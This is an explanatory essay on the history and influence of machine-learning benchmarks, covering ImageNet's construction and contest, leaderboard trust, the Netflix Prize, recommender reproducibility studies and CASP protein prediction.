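Benchmarks have also been compared to the fruit fly. Biologists who want to understand heredity in general often study it in flies, which are easy to obtain, easy to manipulate and fairly simple. A whole field can then build on work with the same animal. But researchers may wrongly assume that what they learn from flies is true of heredity in general. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made this criticism of social media research, which relied on Twitter because it was convenient and treated its unusual users as representative of everybody else.

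Denton and colleagues cite Joan Fujimura's study of the rise of molecular biology in cancer research as a historical parallel. Fujimura attributed that rise to a bandwagon effect, not to how well the methods applied to cancer. If the comparison holds, a dataset's popularity is weak evidence that it suits the purpose it is used for.

Biologists kept using flies because much of what they learned from them applied to other animals. A benchmark can be judged the same way, by whether findings on it apply to other datasets. The evidence for CIFAR-10 is fairly encouraging. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, which has far more images and categories.

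### Less conflict, and a fixed gaze on the present

In *State-of-the-Art*, Alexander Campolo (2025), a researcher at Durham University, offers two hypotheses about how benchmarks affect arguments among researchers. He calls the first "normalizing research", after Thomas Kuhn's term "normal science" for the periods when scientists solve puzzles within an accepted framework instead of disputing it. AI has a long record of bitter disputes, for example between researchers who wrote explicit rules and those who trained neural networks. Campolo suggests that a benchmark lets rivals set such disputes aside, because they need to agree only on the test and can then judge their methods by the scores.

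Campolo borrows part of the explanation from the historian Theodore Porter, who studied how the US Army Corps of Engineers came to rely on cost-benefit analysis. The engineers had no natural liking for the technique but adopted it under political pressure, when others no longer trusted their judgement. Speech researchers were in a similar position after Pierce's letter. Campolo adds that the discipline then began to motivate the researchers, because the feedback was instant.

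This hypothesis implies that theoretical disputes should fade in communities that accept a single benchmark and persist in those that don't. Church's history partly fits, since Pierce's and Chomsky's arguments faded as evaluation became routine. But they could also have faded because statistical methods succeeded, which would have weakened the critics' case however research was judged.

Campolo's second hypothesis, which he calls "extrapolation", concerns time. A benchmark community measures progress by the gap between the latest method and the current best score, rather than by the distance to some final goal. Campolo notes that writers in the 18th century often put the word "present" before "state of the art", as in a 1787 book on navigation, and he thinks the word still applies. Researchers expect the next gain to resemble the last one. When scores reach the ceiling, the community makes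 a harder test. GLUE's creators did this in 2019, when they followed GLUE, which averages scores on nine language tasks, with SuperGLUE.

If Campolo is right, a saturated benchmark will usually lead to a harder benchmark of the same kind, and rarely to a debate about the field's goals. SuperGLUE fits that prediction, but it also has a simpler explanation, since even a community focused on a distant goal would need a new test once the old one was saturated. Campolo also concedes that this focus on the present coexists with much speculation about superintelligence. He offers both hypotheses as starting points for research and doesn't test either.

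### Benchmarking as a sport

Orr and Kang compare benchmarking to sport. A basketball court has the same lines everywhere, so a win in Toronto counts the same as a win in New Orleans. A benchmark similarly lets methods be compared on the same terms, and it also gives people the pleasure and recognition of winning.

Orr and Kang compare benchmarks to sports, and they expect developers to raise their scores in ways that break no rule but don't improve the technology. Something similar happened in a one-day cricket match in 1981, when New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie with Australia. A batsman scores six by hitting the ball over the boundary without a bounce. The Australian bowler, Trevor Chappell, rolled the ball along the ground, which made that practically impossible. The rules allowed it, but people thought it unsporting, and the authorities then banned underarm bowling.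 Orr and Kang argue that benchmarks will have to adapt as sports do.

Comparing a benchmark to infrastructure implies that researchers forget about it, whereas comparing it to a sport implies that they know its rules very well, including the loopholes. Researchers' attitudes to leaderboards are therefore evidence of which comparison fits better.

### Rankings that researchers distrust and still use

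Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed six students and two postdoctoral researchers in computer science about leaderboards for large language models. Three worked in natural language processing, two in human–computer interaction, two in systems and privacy, and one in another area. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes and covered how participants chose models and how much they trusted the rankings.

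Seven of the eight knew that companies can tune a model to a fixed benchmark. One brought up an episode that closely matches Orr and Kang's prediction. Before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta tested many private versions on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The version it entered on the leaderboard differed substantially from the one it released.

Distrust didn't stop some interviewees from using rankings as a rough filter. One described a ranking as a way to limit the search before trying models out. Sadeghi and colleagues call this pragmatic skepticism and attribute it to all eight interviewees, but they counted the attitude in only six and the use of leaderboards as a filter in only three. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. One of those five had never checked a ranking, so it makes little sense to say that this person kept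 using rankings despite distrusting them.

All eight preferred leaderboards based on users' votes to those based on fixed tests, the only point on which they all agreed. This finding has a similar problem, because the interviewer had shown them examples of both kinds and some of them were probably forming an opinion on the spot. Seven relied chiefly on recommendations from colleagues and others they trusted, and one estimated that these accounted for 90% of the models they used.

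All three language researchers interviewed said that reviewers expect a comparison with the best existing models, and one called it a tradition. The two researchers in human–computer interaction felt no such pressure, nor did the two in systems and privacy, where reviewers look for things like formal proofs. The language researchers trusted leaderboards no more than the others did, but they had to publish in a field that uses them. This pattern fits the idea that reviewers hold a task community together more than faith in the scores does. With so few people the evidence is only suggestive, and interviews record what people say about their work, not what they do.

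Pressure from reviewers can also make a benchmark expensive to work on, even though low costs first attracted people to it. One interviewee said that reviewers sometimes asked why a paper hadn't used larger models, which a university laboratory could not afford to run. The data may be free, but matching the best score can take a company's computing budget. One of the language researchers avoided this by looking for problems that the leaderboards covered badly instead of competing on saturated benchmarks.

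## How did ImageNet shape computer vision?

Computer vision research reorganised around a single dataset, ImageNet, in the early 2010s. Researchers at Princeton University began in 2009 to publish the dataset, which contains about 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017, its makers and their collaborators ran a yearly contest on part of it. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that the original paper had more than 76,000 citations by November 2024. People now use "ImageNet moment" for a sudden breakthrough in other fields.

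### Vision research before ImageNet

Vision researchers already had shared tests, but they were small. Caltech 101, from 2004, had about 9,000 images in 101 categories, and researchers usually trained on 15 to 30 images of each. The nearest thing to a common contest was PASCAL VOC, which ran every year from 2005 to 2012. Its organisers released labelled photographs of 20 kinds of object, such as aeroplanes, cats and sofas. Programs had to name the objects in new photographs and, in a harder task, draw a box around each one. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the ImageNet contest's organisers credit PASCAL with the idea of a yearly competition with standard scoring and say they took many design choices from it.

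PASCAL's 2010 edition had 19,737 images. Larger collections had drawbacks. Tiny Images had 80 million pictures, but they were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and perhaps only 10–25% were correctly labeled. Lotus Hill included careful outlines of every object, but researchers had to buy it.

### Building the collection

According to ImageNet's website, its makers started the project because vision research needed more data and a "North Star problem" to aim at. They considered the field's other tasks, including stereo vision, 3D reconstruction and dividing an image into regions, and chose naming objects because they saw it as one of the most fundamental abilities of human and machine vision. So they were trying to steer the field before they had any results. Orr and Kang count ImageNet among the datasets that became benchmarks informally, but *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) already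 offered the data for both training and benchmarking, and a formal contest followed a year later.

Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, had earlier worked on teaching programs a new category from one or a few examples. In their retrospective talk *Where have we been?*, Li and Deng (2017) described the change of plan as a shift of focus from modelling "to data. Lots of data."

ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms together and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. In WordNet, a husky is a working dog, which is a dog, which is a canine, and so on up to mammal. The makers hoped to illustrate most of WordNet's about 80,000 noun groups with 500 to 1,000 images each.

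Labelling was the obstacle. The first plan was to hire undergraduates. Li and Deng worked out the cost for 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate images each, three people checking every image and each person judging two images a second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600 million seconds, or about 19 years

Labelling the images would have taken one person 19 years without a break. The ImageNet team considered having software do part of the job, but a dataset labelled by machines could be no better than the best algorithms of the time, which ImageNet was meant to improve on. The team instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled the images between 2007 and 2010.

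Deng and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Software sent each category's synonyms to several image search engines. Only about 10% of web search results showed the right thing, so the makers needed many candidates. They added broader words to the queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave more than 10,000 images per category on average.
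2. Workers saw a set of candidates with a definition of the category and marked the images that contained it.
3. Several workers voted on each image, and the number of votes needed depended on the category. At least ten people voted on a first sample, which showed how far to trust a vote. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture really showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Software kept asking for votes until the chance was high enough.

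A separate group of people then checked 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the images were correct. But workers had confirmed only that the labelled object was visible in the picture. Each image got one label, even if it showed a desk, a lamp and a mug. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) reports a finding by Tsipras and others that some labels therefore describe a background object that nobody would name first.

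### The annual challenge

ImageNet's 2009 release had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and the collection grew to 21,841 categories. The contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, used 1,000 of them. For the first year the organisers drew categories at random and removed the obscure ones. They also ensured that no category contained another, so "dog" and "husky" could not both be answers. In 2011 they replaced 321 categories, including "New Zealand beach", because a new task asked programs to draw a box around the object and a beach has no clear edge. In 2012 they swapped 90 more for dog breeds, to test whether programs could tell similar things apart, which brought the number of dog categories to about 120. The set then stayed fixed, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 for validation (checking a program during development) and 100,000 for the test.

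The ImageNet challenge resembled DARPA's speech evaluations in having common data, a hidden test set and a workshop afterwards, but any group could enter and no funding depended on the result. Teams sent their predicted labels for the test images to a server. The organisers never released the correct labels for the test sets used after 2010.

Their metric was the top-5 error. A program gave five labels for each image and was right if any of them matched the official one:

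top-5 error = (test images with no match among the five labels) / (all test images)

If a picture labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, a program allowed only one answer has to guess which fruit the label refers to, but a program allowed five can name both. Random guessing with five answers gives an error of 99.5%, and one team had that error rate in 2014.

At first the organisers calculated two other scores besides the top-5 error. One counted only the program's first answer. The other based the penalty on the WordNet hierarchy, so that mistaking one breed of dog for another was penalised less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three scores ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only the top-5 error. The scoring then no longer rewarded teams for making their programs' mistakes more sensible.

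| Year | Winning top-5 error | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 35 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 15 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 29 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 81 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 123 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 157 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 172 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 115 |

The error rates up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues. The later rates and the entry counts come from the organisers' closing slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017). Because the categories changed, the first two years aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

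### The 2012 result

The winning systems in 2010 and 2011 measured small patches of each image with formulas that people had designed, for instance to record the direction of edges. They combined the measurements into one long list of numbers and passed it to a fairly simple classifier. Researchers put most of their effort into finding better formulas and better ways of combining the measurements.

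In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet competition with a neural network that learned directly from the pixels. It was a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image and learns from training examples what the filters should respond to. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 500,000 units and 60 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The team trained it on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, and used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

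AlexNet's top-5 error in the 2012 ImageNet competition was 16.4%. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%. Many accounts give the winning figure as 15.3%, but that belongs to a separate entry that also trained on extra ImageNet pictures, so it isn't fair to compare it with the runner-up's.

The winners of 2010 and 2011 had also beaten the second team by more than five percentage points, but by 2012 the best of the older methods had stopped improving. The runner-up's 26.2% error was slightly worse than the winning score a year earlier, although the extra dog breeds may have made the 2012 test harder. Three more teams with hand-designed features finished between 27.0% and 29.6%. Chance can't explain Toronto's lead. Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly sampled the test images at random to estimate how much each score might vary, and put the Toronto error between 16.0%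 and 16.8% with 99.9% confidence.

Contestants quickly switched to convolutional networks, which most entries used in 2013 and almost all used in 2014. Of the 18 teams that entered the classification task in 2013, 16 beat the 2012 runner-up's score and nine beat Toronto's. Oxford's Visual Geometry Group had come third in 2012 with hand-designed features and an error of 27.0%. Its error fell to 15.2% in 2013, and to 7.3% in 2014 with networks of up to 19 layers.

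The contest made the result hard to dismiss and easy to act on. Every team had the same training images and none had the test labels, so easier data could not explain the gap. Groups that kept their old methods could expect to lose publicly at the next year's contest. The Toronto team published its method, and several of the 2013 teams listed it as their starting point. By 2014 some teams were building on Caffe, free software for such networks. The contest also attracted more teams, with 24 in 2013 compared with 21 in the previous three years combined.

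The contest figures probably overstate how fast the rest of the field changed, because people who enter contests care more about scores than most. But the change did spread, eventually far beyond vision, and Koch and Peterson's complaint that benchmarks narrowed AI research is partly about the results of that spread.

### Data, processors or method

A neural network topped the MNIST digit rankings in 1999, but most vision researchers carried on with other methods. There are three common explanations of why neural networks caught on after 2012, and each gives ImageNet a different role.

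If the data made the difference, ImageNet mattered mainly as training material, and a large free collection without a contest might have had much the same effect. Russakovsky and colleagues lean towards this view, saying that so much training data, along with GPUs and efficient software, made it possible to learn directly from pixels. The ratio of parameters to images supports this view. The Toronto network had about 50 parameters for every training image. On Caltech 101, with 30 images in each category, it would have had about 20,000 per image and could have memorised the pictures.

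But the amount of data can't explain the gap between the teams, since they all had the same images. More data also helped much less than the switch from hand-designed features to a network, which had gained almost ten points. The extra entry that scored 15.3% drew on an ImageNet release with about 14 million images, more than ten times the contest's training set, and gained 1.1 points. Li and Deng quote a later study by Sun and others, who found that performance kept rising steadily each time the amount of data was multiplied by ten, which means that each further gain took far more data than the last.

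GPUs were almost certainly necessary for a network of this size, but they weren't enough on their own. If GPUs alone had made the difference, the change would have come anyway, and ImageNet would only have been where people first noticed it. For the 2011 contest, a University of Amsterdam team trained a conventional classifier on a GPU. It won the new task of drawing a box around the object, but its classification error was 31.0%, five points higher than the winner's.

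If the method made the difference, the benchmark settled a dispute that researchers had failed to settle by argument, because both sides accepted the test. Results on the detection task, in which programs had to find every object in a picture, give some evidence that the method did make the difference. The Amsterdam team's 2013 program scored 22.6 out of 100. The same program trained on the larger 2014 dataset scored 26.3, and the team's new method scored 32.0 on the same data, so the new method raised the score more than the new data did.

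*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, a set of slides on the Sun study, attributes success to the combination of powerful models, large labelled data and computing power. That is probably right, so no single cause gets a fixed share of the credit. The method needed the data and the processors, and older methods had access to both but couldn't use them as effectively. The best-supported claim about the benchmark is that it sped up agreement. Without the contest, somebody would probably still have trained such a network within a few years, but rivals could have doubted the result more easily.

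### A starting point for other tasks

ImageNet soon affected work that had nothing to do with its 1,000 categories. A network trained on the contest data ends in a layer that produces 1,000 scores, one for each category. Suppose a researcher has only 3,000 photographs of diseased leaves. They can replace that last layer with a new one for leaf diseases and continue training on the leaves. The earlier layers already respond to edges, textures and shapes, so the network needs far fewer examples than one that starts from random values. Researchers call the initial training on the contest data pre-training. *Datasets* says that real applications that use the contest data often use it this way.

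Detection was one of the first tasks to change. A method called R-CNN picked out regions of a picture that might contain an object and ran a classification network on each. With the contest's classification images as extra training data, it scored 31.4 on the 2013 detection test, compared with 22.6 for the official winner. In 2014 most of the teams that could use outside data also trained on the classification images. Two teams tested their systems with and without these images and found that they added 1.3 and 3.4 points. These gains are modest, and in one respect they probably overstate the technique's benefit, because ImageNet's detection pictures came largely from the same source as its classification pictures. Researchers then also used the classification images to train systems for segmentation, which means labelling every pixel.

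In 2021, a NeurIPS workshop on ImageNet described the dataset as the "go-to benchmark" for new network designs and training techniques, and models trained on it as a strong starting point for many other tasks. This gave the ImageNet score great influence, because a designer who lowered the error had both a better classifier and a better base for other people's detectors. A design that suited detection but classified badly could not gain attention this way.

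In practice, "ImageNet" came to mean the contest's 2012 data. Li and Deng noted in 2017 that most work still pre-trained on the million or so contest images, although the full collection had about 15 million. The contest ended that year with the error near 2%, and its organisers handed the tasks over to Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Researchers still use the dataset. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) tests a new network design on it, and *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) uses it to study networks whose reasoning people can follow. Because the test labels are still secret, the second paper scores its models on the 50,000 validation images, as many others do. Those images' labels have been public for over a decade, which weakens the protection that the hidden test gave the contest.

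### What the score left out

Li and Deng said they were disappointed that relatively few researchers used the hierarchy, which had been the main reason for using WordNet. They gave the example of a program that isn't sure whether an animal is a wombat and can answer "marsupial" or "mammal" instead, giving up some detail to be right more often. The top-5 error gave no credit for such answers. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) found that the training of network classifiers made no use of the hierarchy, even though their mistakes fell into groups that followed it.

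Teams also put less effort into finding objects than into naming them, even inside the contest. In 2014, every team that entered classification also had to submit boxes showing where the objects were. At least ten teams, about half of them, had box errors above 60%, which suggests that they submitted boxes only because the rules required it. The best classification error that year was 6.7%, compared with 25.3% for naming an object and placing a box on it.

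In 2017, Li and Deng listed remaining problems that went well beyond recognizing objects. One of their pictures shows a man on a scale while another man secretly presses on it with his foot and people nearby laugh. A program that only labels "person", "scale" and "room" would miss why they are laughing. It is harder to show that ImageNet caused researchers to neglect such problems. They also had datasets for driving, 3D reconstruction and faces during those years, and work on relationships between objects might have had to wait for good object recognition anyway. The box results are better evidence, because the same teams had both tasks and could choose where to spend their time.

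The score could also mislead people about what programs could do. Russakovsky and colleagues tested two people on the contest's images. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 with a top-5 error of 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for the best 2014 program on the same images. The second practised on only 100 and had an error of 12.0%. The 2015 winner's error was 3.6%, lower than either person's. But 37% of the first person's mistakes were on closely related categories such as dog breeds, and another 24% came from not realising that a category existed. Much of the programs' advantage therefore came from people's unfamiliarity with the categories. The 2014 program still struggled with thin objects, drawings and photographs with colour filters, which gave the first person little trouble.

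### The categories of people

The contest data had only three categories of people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. The full collection had 2,832, because its makers had taken all its categories from WordNet. In its slides for the 2012 contest, the ImageNet team wrote that WordNet's "idiosyncrasies" might matter less because categorisation wasn't the only goal, but they mattered a great deal for photographs of people.

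In 2019 Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen published a study of these categories. According to a summary by Paullada and colleagues, Crawford and Paglen found millions of pictures of people under offensive labels, including racial slurs. Other labels, such as "debtor" and "snob", described things that no photograph can show. Workers could only apply such labels by stereotype, and a majority vote would then record the stereotype as fact. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, reported that none of the people pictured had consented and that the collection contained pornographic images. They also studied Tiny Images, another dataset that drew on WordNet, which its makers withdrew completely.

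Hanna, Amironesei and Nicole (2021), in *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, argue that people had audited the contents of datasets but had rarely examined the norms and assumptions their makers built in. For example, ImageNet's makers asked several workers whether a picture matched a noun and kept the majority view. This is a sensible way to decide whether a picture shows a cat, but using it for every noun assumed that every noun names something people can recognize by sight.

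*The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) traces how ImageNet's makers responded to the criticism in two steps. They first had crowd workers judge which of the 2,832 people categories were offensive or impossible to picture, and kept 158. The resulting version came out in 2021 with 13.2 million images in 19,167 categories. They then used software and human checkers to look for faces in the contest data, found 562,626 in 17% of the images, and released a copy with the faces blurred. Programs tested on the blurred copy lost very little accuracy.

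Luccioni and Crawford think this falls short. They still found harmful images and categories in the 2021 version, and they object to any system that sorts people into fixed types by appearance, even when the labels are inoffensive. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* adds that a network pre-trained on these images may carry harmful associations into a later task with quite different categories.

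The cleaned version has also seen little use. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models in a popular library of pre-trained networks. Of the 20 that dated from after the 2021 release, only one had used it. Another 24 of the 65 were trained on the 2011 version, which ImageNet's website no longer offers, so copies must have been circulating elsewhere. Researchers probably stay with older versions because they need comparable scores, and so the images that ImageNet's makers removed remain in use.

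## What did contests do for film recommendation and protein structure prediction?

The networks that won the ImageNet contest were soon useful for tasks far beyond its 1,000 categories. Other contests have had less predictable results. Two of them, the Netflix Prize and CASP, followed the common task method. In the Netflix Prize (2006–2009), teams competed to better predict how customers would rate films, but Netflix never used the winning entry. In CASP, which biologists have held every two years since 1994, teams predict the shapes of proteins, and the 2020 round produced a tool that biologists around the world now use.

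### A million dollars for 10%

In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by post. Customers rated films from one to five stars, and a program called Cinematch used the ratings to suggest what to rent next. Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, spent Christmas 2005 trying to improve Cinematch with spreadsheets and concluded that the problem was beyond him. In October 2006 the company offered $1 million to anyone who could beat Cinematch by 10%. Sill (2010), whose team came second, tells this story in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*.

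Contestants could download about 100 million ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films and television series over roughly seven years. Each record had a customer number, a title, a date and a rating. About 99% of the possible ratings were missing, because the average customer had rated only about 200 titles.

To test entries, Netflix took each customer's last nine ratings, or fewer for people who had rated little. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009), a report by a member of the winning team, describes how the company split these 4.2 million ratings at random into three sets. Netflix released the probe set with its ratings, for practice. It withheld the ratings in the quiz and test sets, and contestants had to predict them without knowing which set each belonged to. Quiz scores appeared on a public leaderboard, but the prize depended on test scores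 that only Netflix could see, so a team couldn't win just by tuning its entry to the leaderboard.

The score was the root mean squared error (RMSE):

RMSE = √(sum of (predicted rating − actual rating)² / number of ratings)

Suppose a program predicts one customer's ratings of four films.

| Film | Predicted | Actual | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.3 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| B | 3.9 | 2 | 1.9 | 3.61 |
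| C | 3.4 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| D | 2.8 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The squared errors add up to 4.50, their average is 1.125, and the square root of that, the RMSE, is 1.06. Most of the total comes from film B, because squaring gives large errors more weight. If the program had predicted 3.6 for film B, the RMSE would have been 0.93, which is 12% lower. But the program would still have recommended the four films in the same order, with the one the customer disliked in second place.

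Cinematch, Netflix's own system, had an RMSE of 0.9525 on the test set (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012, *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*). The target was 10% lower, at 0.8572. The quiz set was slightly easier, so its target was 0.8563. Contestants had three years to reduce the typical error by about a tenth of a star.

### Averages, hidden traits and blends

Much of the early progress came from modelling general rating patterns rather than anybody's taste in films. In Koren's example, the average rating of all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more than average, and a customer called Joe usually gives 0.3 less, so the best simple guess for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. Koren's team refined this by letting the averages change over time and by accounting for how many films a customer had rated that day. People who rate dozens at once are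 mostly remembering films they saw long ago, and they remember some of them mainly because they loved or hated them.

These refinements brought the RMSE down to 0.9278 on the quiz set, well below Cinematch's 0.9514. But Koren points out that such a predictor can't make personal recommendations, because it has no information about which customers like which films. It was useful in the contest because it removed these effects from the data, so other models could be fitted to customers' tastes.

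The most successful way to model taste was matrix factorisation, which describes each film and each customer with a list of numbers. Suppose the numbers stand for violence, humour and music, each from 0 to 5. A customer who loves musicals might have 1, 3 and 5, and a war film 5, 1 and 1. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 5 + 3 + 5 = 13. A musical comedy with 0, 4 and 5 gets 0 + 12 + 25 = 37, so it is the better suggestion. In practice nobody chooses the traits. The program starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until they reproduce the known ratings, and people can only sometimes tell what a trait means. Sill describes one with teen comedies at one end and *Citizen Kane* at the other.

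Contestants also learned to combine models. A programmer who called himself Simon Funk had published his matrix factorisation method on his website, and others built on it. BellKor, a team from AT&T, won a $50,000 prize for the best progress in the first year by blending 107 algorithms. The blend was 8.43% better than Cinematch. A blend is a weighted average of many predictions, so a poor model can help if its mistakes differ from the other models' mistakes. One of Sill's favourite models used only the day of the week, because people gave slightly lower ratings on Mondays.

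Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), members of the team that won the main prize, explain in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* that they stopped training each model when the blend was most accurate, not when the model itself was. This was a sensible way to lower the error score, but it made the individual models less accurate.

Progress in the Netflix Prize slowed so much that teams merged to pool their models. On 26 June 2009 BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, an alliance of three teams, passed the 10% improvement required to win, which gave everyone else 30 days to beat it. Sill and about 30 others formed The Ensemble and finished first on the public leaderboard. On the secret test set both teams had an RMSE of 0.8567. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it submitted 20 minutes earlier.

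Orr and Kang report 104 algorithms in the winning entry, but Töscher and colleagues' statistical analysis implies that the final blend had about 820 sets of predictions. Eighteen of them would have been enough to pass the 10% improvement target, though 11 of those 18 were themselves blends of other models.

### The parts Netflix used

Netflix used some of the contest's results. According to Amatriain's *Big & Personal*, a 2013 paper from inside the company, Netflix engineers examined BellKor's 107 algorithms after the first year and picked the two best. One was matrix factorisation, with an RMSE of 0.8914, and the other was a type of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, with 0.8990. A simple blend of the two had an RMSE of about 0.88, roughly 7.5% better than Cinematch. The engineers had to adapt the algorithms to handle more than five billion ratings instead of 100 million,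 and to take in new ratings as they arrived. Netflix then put both into service and was still using them in 2013.

Two algorithms from the first year had given Netflix about three-quarters of the improvement it had asked for. The company tested some of the newer methods in the final entry and decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. Some of the remaining error may have been impossible to remove, because people don't rate the same film consistently. Amatriain thinks this inconsistency set a limit fairly close to the 10% target.

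Netflix's business had also changed. A 2012 company blog post, quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won*, explains that Netflix began streaming in 2007, a year into the contest. DVD renters chose carefully because discs took days to arrive and exchange, and Netflix learned their opinions only from ratings. Streaming viewers want something to watch immediately and can give up after five minutes, and Netflix can see when they do.

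Netflix therefore needed a good order for a list of suggestions more than an accurate guess at a rating. Amatriain illustrates this with a simple formula:

score = w₁ × popularity + w₂ × predicted rating + b

The program learns the weights w₁ and w₂ from people's past choices (b is a constant), then sorts the films by score. Popularity alone works fairly well, since most people are likely to watch what others watch, but it gives everyone the same list. Adding the predicted rating makes the list personal. Thousands of people had spent three years improving predicted ratings, which are one of the two inputs to this formula, and Netflix's real system had many more inputs.

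Sill gives a more positive account than Netflix's engineers. He wrote in 2010 that many of the winning techniques were already in Cinematch and that customer loyalty had since risen. The two accounts are compatible if he meant the earlier algorithms, but Netflix didn't publish evidence separating their effect on loyalty from that of streaming. In 2017, Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* announced that a thumbs-up and thumbs-down would replace the star ratings that the contest had been about. Netflix's help pages now list recommendation signals such as the time of day, the device and how long someone watched a title.

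### Recommender research after the prize

The Netflix Prize attracted 5,169 teams, and Koren saw a clear spike in publications on recommendation. According to *Datasets*, the contest popularised the task of filling in missing ratings so much that people sometimes call the task the Netflix problem. A field that had worked with small datasets now had a large one, a clear question and a set of strong methods. Researchers kept proposing new ways to predict star ratings for years after Netflix had turned to ranking.

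Researchers had little choice about the data, because Netflix didn't release its viewing records. Netflix announced a second contest in August 2009, but the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had already identified some customers in the first dataset by matching their ratings with reviews they had posted under their own names on the film website IMDb. After lawsuits and an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission, Netflix cancelled the second contest.

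Other researchers worked on ranking, which they call top-n recommendation. Many tested their methods on old rating data, sometimes converting the stars into a yes or no. By the late 2010s most new methods used neural networks, and most papers reported improving on the state of the art.

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) checked these claims for ranking rather than for predicting star ratings. They collected 18 papers on neural methods from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 and tried to repeat the experiments with the original code and data. If either was missing, they wrote to the papers' authors and waited 30 days. They could reproduce only seven papers. They then added older, simpler methods to each comparison and tuned them carefully. One was the nearest-neighbour method, which recommends items similar to those a person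 already likes.

Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural ones. In one test on data from Epinions, a consumer review website, a neural method put the item that researchers had held back among its top five suggestions for 42% of users, while recommending the most popular items to everybody did so for 54%. The seventh method clearly beat the simple ones, but on the Netflix data it only roughly matched a well-tuned linear model from 2011 on the main ranking measure.

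*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a larger follow-up by the same group, covered 26 papers. The group could reproduce 12, and older methods outperformed 11 of those. One baseline was a matrix factorisation method for viewing and purchase records, which two members of the team that later won the Netflix Prize helped publish in 2008. It beat a neural method called DMF on every measure and trained in four minutes, compared with almost five days for DMF.

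Neither study shows whether the gains in the papers it failed to reproduce were real. The researchers also retuned the older methods but mostly kept the neural papers' reported settings, reasoning that the data and procedure were the same. Since one group did both studies, the follow-up isn't independent confirmation. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues summarise a separate check by Steffen Rendle and others, which found the same problem in predicting star ratings. Many algorithms published between 2015 and 2019 didn't beat properly tuned older ones.

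Most of these papers worked on the same kind of problem as the Netflix Prize, but without its rules. During the contest, everyone had the same hidden ratings and the same score. In the follow-up's 12 reproducible papers, researchers used 18 datasets, several ways of splitting them and a range of metrics. They also chose which competing methods to compare with and how carefully to tune them. That freedom makes it easy to find an improvement by chance, just as repeated entries to a benchmark make a lucky record more likely. If each of ten independent measures has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a significant gain, the chance that at least one will do so is again about 40%.

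### Predicting proteins blind

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence is easy, but working out the shape by experiment can take months or years, so biologists have long tried to compute the shape from the sequence.

Researchers used to test their programs on proteins whose shapes they already knew, which made it hard to tell prediction from hindsight. The biologist John Moult and colleagues founded CASP, short for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to remove that doubt. Each round works as follows:

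1. Laboratories that have just worked out a structure, or are about to, give the organisers the sequence and keep the structure confidential.
2. The organisers publish the sequences over several months. Automatic programs have about three days to return a prediction, and teams of people have about three weeks.
3. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures. They know the teams only by number.
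4. The participants meet at the end of the year to discuss the results and methods, and the assessors publish their findings.

Nobody can train on the answers or look them up, because they aren't public when the predictions are due.

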